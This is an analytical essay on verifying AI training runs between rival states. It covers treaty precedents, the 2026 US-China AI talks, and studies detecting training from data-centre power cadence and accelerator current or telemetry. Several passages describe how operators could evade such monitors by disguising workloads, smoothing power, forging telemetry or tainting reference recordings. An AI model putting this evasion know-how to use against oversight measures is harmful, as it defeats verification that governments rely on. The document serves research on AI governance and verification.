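# Letting rivals observe AI development: shared power data, overflights and visits timed to training runs

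## What a cooperative measure is, and what rivals have agreed so far

States that fear each other's work on artificial intelligence could agree to open part of it to outside view. Arms controllers call this a cooperative measure, meaning something a state agrees to do so that others can observe its activities better than they could unaided. The host is the state under observation together with its companies, and the observer is the rival state or a body acting for it. Three such measures might suit AI. The host could send the observer the power-meter readings of its large data centres. It could let foreign aircraft fly over them, much as the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly over one another's territory. Or it could receive foreign visitors when a large AI model goes into training.

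None of the three measures requires the host to stop or limit anything. Most arms control inspections check compliance with a limit, and the treaties that gave cooperative measures their name did set limits. But a state can also let its rivals observe it with no limit in place, so that they have less to guess at.

### Training runs and the moments a state could announce

A large AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, and training sets them. The computers feed the model a batch of text or other data, measure how far its output falls from the target, adjust the numbers slightly to shrink the error, and repeat with the next batch. A training run is this whole computation, and it often lasts weeks or months. A frontier run aims to produce a model at least as capable as any in existence. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The same machines can do both training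 and inference, which is much of the reason AI is hard to observe from outside.

Training runs use accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best-known kind is the graphics processor (GPU). Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Every accelerator has a peak rate, but it achieves a lower one because it spends part of its time waiting for data or for results from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that it achieves. A frontier run needs a great many accelerators working in step, so it can only take place in a large data centre with an unusually large supply of electricity. Companies run most of these data centres, and "operator" here means the company that runs an observed data centre.

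A government could send others a statement, called a notification, when a site opens, when a training run starts and when the run finishes. The first would report where the data centre is and what it is for, which makes it a declared site, and perhaps how many accelerators it holds. The second would give the run's start date, expected length and planned number of operations, and the third would give the actual figures. The start of a run is hard to define because developers make smaller trial runs beforehand, a big run can crash and resume from a saved copy, and further rounds of training usually follow the main one, sometimes in another building.

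Outsiders can already learn a fair amount without the host's help. Satellites photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, companies tell investors about their projects and apply for grid connections, and anyone can test a model once it goes on sale. Outsiders learn much less from these sources about whether the machines in a particular building are training a new model this month, how large the run is, and when it will end. A notification would supply those facts, but observers would have only the host's word for them. A government could understate the size of a run, announce it late, or fail to mention the most important one. An observer who cannot check a notification cannot tell whether it is honest, and a cautious observer will keep planning for the worst.

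### Open roofs: the INF and START I displays

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar gap with mobile missiles. Each relied on its national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that a state uses to watch another without the other's help. Satellites could count missile silos, which don't move, but they couldn't see a mobile launcher parked in a garage. Two treaties dealt with this problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and START I of 1991 limited the two sides' long-range nuclear forces. Both treaties prohibited interference with the other side's satellites. They also prohibited concealment that would impede verification, but made an exception for ordinary shelters at missile bases. The garages could therefore stay shut except when the cooperative measures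 opened them for a few hours at a time.

Article XII of the INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) let each side name a base and request a display. Within six hours, the host had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters there, bring out every missile on its launcher, and leave them in plain view until twelve hours after the request. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (FAS), which the US government sent with the treaty when submitting it for ratification, called these steps "cooperative measures to enhance verification by national technical means".

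The displays applied to bases for road-mobile missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres, which remained legal under the treaty. The worry was that the outlawed Soviet SS-20, which looked much like the permitted SS-25, could be hidden in the SS-25's shelters. The right to these displays was to end when a treaty on strategic arms took effect, or after three years at the latest. It expired in 1991, before START I entered into force in December 1994.

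START I used the same method more broadly. Its Article XII, as printed in the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, covered road-mobile and rail-mobile launchers and heavy bombers.

| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| What the host displayed | Road-mobile missiles with a range above 5,500 km | Road-mobile launchers, rail-mobile launchers or heavy bombers, one kind per request |
| Display starts | Within 6 hours of the request | Within 12 hours of the request |
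| Display lasts until | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Requests per year | 6 | 7 |
| Limit on repeats | One base at a time | At most two a year for any one base, parking site or air base |

Under either treaty the observer had at least six hours of open view, and it could time a request so that one of its satellites would pass overhead in that window. A single START request could cover no more than a tenth of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers, so even seven requests spent on nothing else would have left at least three tenths unseen. The deterrent was that the observer chose the place and time. A host with launchers to hide could not know which base would come next, and it had at most twelve hours to move them.

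The drafters also protected the host's interests. Nobody entered the base. A bomber under repair could stay in its hangar if the host identified it within twelve hours. If circumstances beyond the host's control made a display impossible, it was cancelled and the observer could use its request later. The observer could not request a display at a site it had already chosen for inspection until the inspectors had left.

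One provision of START I comes close to the idea of observing a training run. Under a separate 1989 agreement, the two countries notified each other in advance of major exercises with heavy bombers. Article XIII of START I barred inspections of the air bases involved during such an exercise, which could last up to 30 days. Once the host reported that the exercise had ended, the observer had 30 days to request a display of the bombers at one of those bases, and this request did not count towards its seven. For the treaty's purposes, an exercise began at the date and time given in the notification. An agreement on AI could define the start of a training run in the same way.

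START I also included a forerunner of shared power data. Telemetry is measurements that an instrument automatically sends elsewhere, such as the readings a missile transmits on its own performance during a test. Article X required each side to broadcast these readings in a form the other could receive, and then to hand over recordings.

START I expired in December 2009, and the INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal over Russian violations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts. Their displays remain a useful model, with the large reservation that a measure for AI has to reveal an activity, which is harder to display than the numbers of objects the treaties dealt with. A satellite can count objects once they stand in the open. But if the operator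 of a data centre took off its roof, a satellite would photograph rows of cabinets that look the same whether they are training a model, answering customers or standing idle.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China said in 2026 that they would resume official contact on AI safety after a two-year break. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) proposed a modest test of success: each side should see enough of what the other fears from AI, and is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. The column also reported that a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Any request to look inside Chinese data centres would meet the same suspicion.

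The first concrete proposal came on 20 September 2026. After talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*, Associated Press).

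President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. The Chinese government's account of the outcome, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists an AI dialogue as the seventh of eight items. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet next in November 2026, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version is the same in substance but calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

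A week after the visit, some of this was still unsettled. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reported that Bessent was again talking of a plan to propose a notification process for cases where something goes wrong with AI, and that he expected Beijing to accept it. Bessent and He had discussed dangers including AI agents out of anyone's control and private groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Both dangers threaten both governments, which makes them easier to discuss than what either government is building for itself. Washington had also set a limit on the talks. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

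Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said after the meeting that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

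None of these understandings, as the two governments have described them, provides for power meters, overflights or visits to data centres. The proposals Bessent has described in public concern incidents. Either government, or a third country, may have raised one of the three measures in private, but nothing Washington or Beijing has announced suggests this.

The incident channel is still the closest thing to a foundation that exists. A government uses it when it judges that something has gone wrong, and it can always decide that nothing has. A duty to announce training runs would instead apply to planned events, whether or not anything had gone wrong. An observer that found signs of a large unannounced run would then have grounds for a complaint, but it would need some way of finding those signs.

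### An example site

An invented data centre serves as a common example for comparing what each measure would reveal. The host has declared a site with 400,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The site draws 1 gigawatt, or 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment. The operator uses the whole site for one 90-day training run at 40% utilisation.

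The size of the run follows in three steps:

- Peak rate of the site: 400,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ = 10²¹ operations per second.
- Achieved rate: 40% of that, or 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second.
- Total: 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives roughly 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations.

A steady draw of 1 gigawatt over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, uses 2,160 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example site would pass that threshold about seven hours into the run.

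If the host gave notice at all three moments, it would report the 400,000 accelerators when the site opened, the planned 90 days when the run began, and the 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations when the run ended. The observer would want to check each number independently.

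## A power meter at the site boundary: can it show that training is under way?

The simplest instrument an observer could ask for is an electricity meter at the point where power enters a declared site. It stays outside the halls and records only the site's total power draw at each moment. At the example site it would read about 1 gigawatt, which fits the 400,000 accelerators the host declared, but the reading might be much the same if the machines were answering customers' queries instead of training a model. At smaller sites the total is even less informative. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, points out that a steady load of 10 megawatts blends in with hundreds of other data centres, so its size alone does not identify a site as an AI facility. To learn whether training is under way, the observer has to look at how the power changes from one second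 to the next.

### Why training has a rhythm

Each new batch of data starts another round of the training cycle, called an iteration. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA describe its effect on electricity use in a joint paper, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*:

1. Each accelerator takes its own share of the current batch of data and works out how the model's numbers should change. During this phase it draws close to its rated maximum power.
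2. The accelerators exchange and combine their results. Most of their arithmetic units now have nothing to do, and power can fall close to the idle level.
3. Every accelerator makes the same combined adjustment to the model, and all of them start on the next batch together.

The third step makes the rhythm visible from outside. In training, 400,000 machines speed up and slow down together, so the whole site's power rises and falls with each iteration. If they did so at unrelated moments, their changes in power would mostly cancel out. The site's regular rise and fall is called the iteration cadence, and it often repeats about once a second.

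Engineers look for such rhythms in a power spectrum, a graph that shows how strongly a recording oscillates at each frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A rhythm that repeats once a second appears as a narrow line at 1 Hz.

Inference has no such common rhythm. The serving software adds new requests to a batch and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Different groups of machines also serve different customers without waiting for one another. The power still fluctuates, but over a wide band of frequencies, and no single frequency stands out.

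### A simulated data centre

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter at the site boundary could pick out the line. They had no recordings from a real site, so they generated artificial ones. Their simulated data centre gives 90% of its peak computing power to one large job, either a training run or inference, and the observer has to tell which. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which train a finished model further, share the rest.

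Kimpson and colleagues simulated the training job with a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) built in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study effects on the grid. In each run, iterations repeat 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computing takes up 55 to 80% of an iteration, and the job's power then drops by about 30% while the accelerators exchange results. Some of a site's equipment draws constant power, which makes the swing a smaller share of the site's total. After Kimpson and colleagues allow for this, the example site's power would still rise and fall by roughly 250 megawatts about once a second.

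Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own model and deliberately made it noisy. Their simulated inference produces more fluctuating power in the relevant frequency band than training does, but spreads it across the band. A detector that measured only how much the load fluctuated would therefore get the answer wrong.

### Following a line that moves

The cadence of a real training run drifts. Every iteration waits for the slowest accelerator, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. This drift makes the obvious test, which looks for a sharp peak at one frequency, less reliable. When the simulated cadence was steady, the test caught 98% of training runs. It caught 59% with a typical drift of 0.1 Hz and only 23% with 0.4 Hz, because the drift spread the signal's power over many neighbouring frequencies.

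Kimpson and colleagues instead used a line tracker, a method that sonar operators developed for following the hum of a ship and that physicists later adapted to search for gravitational waves. It takes a recording 300 seconds long and cuts it into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame it computes a separate spectrum, covering 0.3 to 1.7 Hz in 23 narrow bins. It then searches for the best path through the frames, choosing one bin in each. The score of the best path is

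V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j. L(kⱼ, j) measures how far that bin stands out, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its power to the median power of all the bins in the same frame. The first sum adds up L along the path. The second counts how many bins the path moves between one frame and the next, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the penalty for each bin moved. "Max" means the tracker takes the highest total any path can reach.

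The penalty for moving between bins separates a drifting line from noise. If a real line shifts by one bin, the path following it loses one unit of L, equivalent to a 2.7-fold difference in power, but then gains the line's brightness in frame after frame. Noise has bright spots too, but they are scattered, so a path that jumped from one to the next would soon lose more in penalties than it gained in brightness.

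The tracker reports training when V exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, meaning that 1% of recordings without a large training run would also exceed it. In one of their illustrations, the threshold is about 0.91 and a recording of inference scores 0.73. They ran 200 recordings of each kind at every level of drift. The tracker detected every training run at drifts of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift they tried. For comparison, they built a near-ideal test that used the exact spectra of both kinds of load. It detected every run, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points.

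A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at a site that runs only inference, because a day contains 288 recordings. No government could base a complaint on such alarms. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a rule that adds up evidence across recordings and reports training only when the running total is very unlikely to be due to chance. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this rule raised three false alarms, or about one every two years for a single site.

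### The minimum meter

The tracker works only if the meter takes at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second.

Both limits follow from the speed of the cadence. A meter that takes one reading a second samples a once-a-second swing at the same point in each cycle, so the swing disappears from the record. In the simulation, this cut detection to 33%, and one reading every two seconds left the tracker no better than chance. Averaging each reading over a full second has a similar effect, because the highs and lows of the cycle cancel out, and detection fell to 32%.

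These numbers depend on the meter and on the site's electrical equipment. Some meters filter out fast oscillations before taking a reading, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. The site's equipment also must not suppress the frequencies around the cadence. When it removed 90% or more of the swing close to 1 Hz, the tracker detected only about half of the runs.

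Most existing power records are far too coarse to show the cadence of training. Utilities compare planned with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. Even an operator's own records may be too coarse. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's monitoring system reads the most important electrical equipment every three seconds at best. If a host shared a feed from such a system, the data could not show the cadence.

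Suitable instruments are nonetheless common on the grid. Many transmission companies use recorders that report 30 or 60 times a second. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, considers this rate too slow only for oscillations much faster than the training cadence. Some utilities now require fast recording at large customers' sites. The power company Evergy, for example, has changed its connection rules to do so, according to Eubanks (2025) in *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony*, submitted to the Missouri utility regulator.

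Giving the observer control of the meter is harder. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the observer owns the meter, chooses its settings, and can tell if anyone has tampered with it. The meter must also cover everything that supplies the site, including any generators behind the fence. Data from the host's utility would meet none of these conditions without further safeguards.

### Other loads with a regular beat

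A line in the spectrum shows only that something at the site follows a regular schedule, which need not be training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate detectors, each of which weighed several features of the recording, on five simulated loads that were not training. The loads included a repetitive scientific-style calculation, a power controller that switched up and down, and inference requests that arrived in regular waves. Every detector classified each load as training in at least 97% of recordings.

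An honest site could easily run some of these loads. An operator may set aside a pool of machines for reading customers' prompts, or run a large batch of test questions overnight, and either job can produce a training-like cycle. The hardware's own power control can also produce a cycle, which the researchers measured at between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on a single NVIDIA A100 accelerator.

That last problem should shrink at a large site. The control loops of separate cards are not in step, so their combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of cards, while the swing from training grows in proportion to the number itself. With 400,000 cards, the ratio of the training swing to the control-loop swing would be more than 600 times what it is for one card. For the other loads, Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the observer keep a list of the lines these loads are known to produce at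 each site. The observer would need access to the hardware and the host's cooperation to compile it.

The meter is also a poor guide to which job produced a line and how large that job is. An agreement might well permit fine-tuning, or training below some size, and those jobs produce lines too. Sensors on the chips and estimates of total computing can help identify the job and its size, but they require closer access or assumptions about the hardware.

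### If the operator disguises the run

An operator who knew about the tracker could try to disguise a training run. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. In 43 of them, the tracker still detected training in at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. The most effective disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of the recordings.

But the operator has to keep the training hidden for the whole run. The observer using the rule that accumulates evidence caught 44% of the runs with this disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would catch few more, because nearly all of the runs still undetected after a day left too faint a trace for the rule ever to flag them.

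In a small experiment on real hardware, the operator using the disguise also needed 93% more computing to bring a model to the same level of performance, and still 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings to suit it. At the example site, an extra 93% would turn a 90-day run into one of about 174 days and nearly double the electricity bill. But the experiment used a language model with only 30 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, and nobody has shown that the increase is as large at full scale. A determined operator might also think of disguises beyond the eight kinds tested.

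### What meters at real sites have recorded

All the detection rates come from simulated power, so their accuracy at real sites depends on how closely those sites match the simulation. Ko and Zhu could check their model only loosely, against public traces and engineers' experience, because companies keep detailed site measurements private. Kimpson and colleagues' model of inference has even weaker support, because they based it on how serving software schedules its work and have not compared it with measured power.

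Published recordings are scarce. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents on the electrical behaviour of data centres and similar loads and found 19 sets of field observations. Most of these describe how sites reacted to faults on the grid. A few recordings show training or something similar.

Choukse and colleagues published the power trace of a large production training job on racks of NVIDIA H100 accelerators. Its fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. They report that power in such jobs swings anywhere from about once a second to once every few tens of seconds, depending on the job's size. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reproduces three more real traces. One has brief dips while the accelerators wait for one another, another has bursts of work with short gaps between them, and the third alternates between high and low power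 in nearly a square wave.

Eubanks attached to her testimony a white paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid. The paper includes a recording from closer to the grid, covering a 50-megawatt block of a 200-megawatt training site as a training run begins. At the steepest point, the block's power draw changed by almost half of its reference load in a quarter of a second, and it kept jumping up and down as training continued. NERC adds that current inference does not produce such rapid ramps, which supports the contrast between training and inference that the method depends on.

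By far the longest record comes from Virginia. In July 2025, engineers at the utility Dominion Energy noticed power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line just after another line nearby had gone out of service, and at first suspected that the grid was becoming unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a data centre rated at 100 megawatts and then examined about a year of its measurements. In the summer of 2024 the site's power draw oscillated at 0.7 Hz, but this oscillation later disappeared. Another, at 0.4 Hz, appeared almost a year after the site opened. The most common oscillation was at 0.2 Hz, and its frequency drifted continuously in December 2024 but held steady in 2025. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

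In this record, as in the simulation, a rhythm inside a large data centre reached the grid, where an instrument could detect it, and its frequency sometimes drifted. The swing was smaller, at 10 to 15% of the site's rating compared with about a quarter in the simulation.

The frequencies fit less well, because Kimpson and colleagues searched between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz and Dominion's most common line falls below that band. Other engineers also expect slow rhythms. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses iterations of one to ten seconds for training large language models, or 0.1 to 1 Hz, and Chatterjee (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives the same range for the slow oscillations that AI training can cause. The observer could extend the search downwards but would need longer frames, since a 16-second frame contains fewer than two cycles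 of a 0.1 Hz rhythm. Slow rhythms may also be detectable inside the present band. A swing that isn't perfectly smooth produces weaker lines at multiples of its frequency, as the Dominion engineers saw with the 0.4 Hz line, so a 0.2 Hz rhythm could leave traces there, though Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

Mishra and colleagues also never established that the Virginia data centre was training anything, even with a year of excellent measurements and a commercial relationship with the customer. They refer only to "load duty cycle", and they write that asking customers what causes each pattern is valuable but impractical on a large scale. A foreign observer with the same data but no relationship with the customer would know less than they did.

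### Power smoothing for the grid's sake

Utilities want to eliminate these swings. Power plants and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that swings at one of those frequencies can build up vibrations that damage equipment. NERC issued its most serious level of alert in May 2026 over data centres and other computing loads, citing sudden disconnections and significant oscillations (Cuthrell, 2026, *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*). One US utility, Southern Company, now caps a site's oscillations between 0.1 and 5 Hz at 10 megawatts, according to Cheerla. The example site swings by about 250 megawatts, so it could not connect there without smoothing its load.

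Operators can smooth out the power swings of training in several ways. NVIDIA's GB200 accelerator has a built-in setting that keeps its power from dropping below a chosen floor. Choukse and colleagues report that the floor can be at most 90% of the chip's rated power, while brief peaks of 110% remain possible, so the setting reduces the swings but doesn't remove them. In their simulation, it raised energy use by 10.5%. Batteries in the racks waste less energy, because they charge during the pauses and discharge while the accelerators compute. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines such storage with filters and keeps a rack's fluctuations within grid limits without changing the training software.

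Meta chose software that gives the accelerators filler arithmetic whenever the real work pauses. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 accelerators. They report that on a cluster filling a whole data-centre region, the software completely removed the pulses in power draw caused by training and slowed the training by less than 3%.

Power smoothing is the most serious weakness of a boundary meter for the observer, because it can hide the signs of training. Kimpson and colleagues argue that hiding training carries a heavy penalty, at least 80% in extra computing. Smoothing has an overhead of only a few per cent, and honest operators have good reason to install it. An observer who found no line at a smoothed site could not conclude that nobody was training there, or treat the smoothing itself as a sign of bad faith.

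Kimpson and colleagues did not include full smoothing in their simulation, but they suggest a way to detect training when batteries smooth the power. The observer could place a second meter between the batteries and the accelerators, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training cadence. This is fairly simple if the batteries are in a separate building, but Choukse and colleagues recommend putting them in the racks, which would require a meter inside the halls. Filler arithmetic is harder for the observer to deal with, because the power going into the accelerators is already smooth and there is no battery to measure.

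Partial smoothing may leave a detectable signal. Southern Company's cap would still allow the example site a swing of about 1% of its total power. The tracker compares a line with its surroundings, so a faint line can stand out if the rest of the load is steady. None of these studies ran a tracker on measured power from a smoothed site, and that experiment would do more than any further simulation to show how useful a boundary meter is.

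An agreement could also borrow from the missile displays of the INF Treaty and START I. On request, the host would switch off the smoothing for five minutes, long enough for one recording. The grid company would have to consent, and at a very large site it might allow this for only a small share of the machines. That would be enough, because all the accelerators in a run share one cadence. Such a display could confirm a run that the host had announced, but it would be much less useful for detecting an unannounced one, because the request would warn the host.

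## Meters on the chips, and how much computing they can account for

The boundary meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated can detect a regular schedule, but it leaves the observer unsure whether the machines did the work the host declared, and how much of it they did. Experiments in 2026 suggest that sensors closer to the accelerators help a good deal in identifying the kind of work, but much less in measuring the amount.

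### A probe on one chip's power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the cables that feed a single NVIDIA H200 accelerator. The coil is a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, so it works from outside the cable and the chip needs no modification. They took ten million readings a second, whereas two a second can be enough for a boundary meter.

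They made 930 recordings of five seconds each. Of these, 680 came from seventeen openly available language models, which the chip ran for inference and trained in three ways. The rest came from 25 tasks unrelated to AI, including idling. A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

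Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that inference lacks. Memory limits the speed of this step, so the arithmetic units do less and the current dips briefly. Most of the useful information was below about 20 kHz, and the classifier did nearly as well with one reading in 256, so a much simpler instrument might be enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. Two years earlier, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024)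 had worried that a state could make training pass for inference by accepting a 20% slowdown. The measured slowdowns are larger, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might still accept them.

The example site has 400,000 accelerators. An observer probably wouldn't put a coil on each, but a sample might be enough. If a hidden run occupied a tenth of the site, the probability that fifty coils on randomly chosen accelerators would all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the operator cannot steer the run around the coils and that the classifier makes no mistakes. So far, the classifier has been shown to work on only one chip.

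### The chip's own counters

Accelerators already take many measurements of their own operation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips routinely report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in large data centres. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. After learning from eight of the GPU models, it was right more than 99% of the time on the ninth. This matters because an observer may never have owned the host's latest chips.

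Rahman and Tajdari also invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. After five rounds they had twenty families of disguise. The classifier caught an average of 92% of runs whose disguise was new to it, and nearly all of those that used several chips at once. It did worst, at 43 to 87%, when the disguise's designer had been able to study an earlier version of the classifier in detail. An observer would therefore want to keep its classifier secret, but the host would want to know exactly what the observer was doing with its data.

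The classifier mistook about 3% of recordings of other work for training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag roughly 12,000 accelerators at the example site at any moment, even if all 400,000 were serving customers. The observer could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, or look for many flagged chips working together, but both approaches need testing at scale.

The larger problem is that the readings pass through software the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a dishonest operator could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results hold only if the chips have tamper-resistant counters, the readings are digitally signed, and the operator cannot replace the monitoring software. An outside probe avoids most of these requirements, but somebody has to install and guard it.

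### Checking the power against a declaration

Both classifiers look for signs of training in general. If the host has declared what its machines are doing, the observer can instead check whether their power use matches the declaration. Scher and Thiergart proposed having an inspector review the code and record the chips' power use while the chips run approved work. From then on, the inspector needs only power readings to look for departures from the recorded signature.

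Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea by using a coil on an H200's power supply to record 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was idling and serving a small language model (reading prompts and generating answers). A program learned the pattern of this work from recordings that included no model training, and separate recordings of declared work set the threshold for suspicion. The monitor examined the current in five-second windows, each starting one second after the last, and raised an alarm when three out of five successive windows were suspicious.

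With a good reference recording, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in any of five ways. Kimpson also hid episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in a day of inference. The monitor caught all 188 eligible episodes, typically within three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip per day would be far too many for a site with thousands of probes.

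An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Tasks unrelated to AI kept the alarm on almost continuously, and an honest operator's new software would do the same if nobody had recorded it. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to ask questions but may have an innocent explanation.

The comparison with a declaration still has an advantage over a ready-made classifier. Kimpson tested the new recordings with two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One classed every stretch of prompt reading as training. The other accepted nearly all of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Both classifiers had been trained on data from the same type of chip, so the 97% accuracy evidently does not carry over to every new workload.

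### Why the reference recording needs a witness

A signature check can be no more reliable than the recording it uses. Kimpson tested this by degrading the recording in several ways, and the failures fell into two groups.

Some of the monitor's failures were easy to notice. When the reference recording included no idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That makes the monitor useless, but the observer knows to fix the recording.

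Other failures gave no outward sign. If training takes place while the observer is making the reference recording, the monitor can end up classifying training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work, so its output looks the same as at an honest site. In some tests, a small share of training in the recording was enough to cause this. An incomplete recording could have the same effect if the missing work appeared in the data used to set the threshold. One such monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes.

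The observer can check whether a monitor has failed silently by having the chip run known training. In Kimpson's experiment, a working monitor flagged all of this training, and one blinded monitor flagged 0.17%. But another blinded monitor passed the test and still missed a disguised run, so the observer would need test cases that closely resemble the declared work.

References that Kimpson built from a few minutes of a single day's recording wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A usable reference therefore has to span several sessions, and it has to cover every kind of work the site does. An operator that serves dozens of models would have far more to record than Kimpson did, and would have to record again after major software changes.

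Metering therefore depends on physical access, because someone the observer trusts has to be present when the recording is made and has to know what the chips are running at the time. Scher and Thiergart warn that even an inspector with access to the code may find it hard to confirm that the machines are running it. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty when they identify warheads by comparing them with a template, because they first have to establish that the template came from a real warhead.

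### From energy to operations

The coils in these experiments respond only to changes in current, so they cannot measure total energy, but an ordinary electricity meter can. The remaining problem is to convert energy into a number of operations, the figure the host would report when a run ends.

The total for the example site was the peak rate multiplied by the utilisation, the running time and the number of accelerators. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes the same calculation for audits of cloud companies. The manufacturer provides the peak rate, the host declares the number of accelerators, and a power record shows roughly how long the machines were busy. None of these sources shows the utilisation, which was 40% in the worked example.

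Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, give an idea of how much utilisation varies. They work at NVIDIA, and they describe 35 to 50% as the healthy range for training, but a two-week review of some of the company's own clusters found an average of about 20%. The example site's 2,160 gigawatt-hours would fit a wide range of utilisations:

| Utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Energy per operation, including cooling |
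|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 picojoules |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 picojoules |
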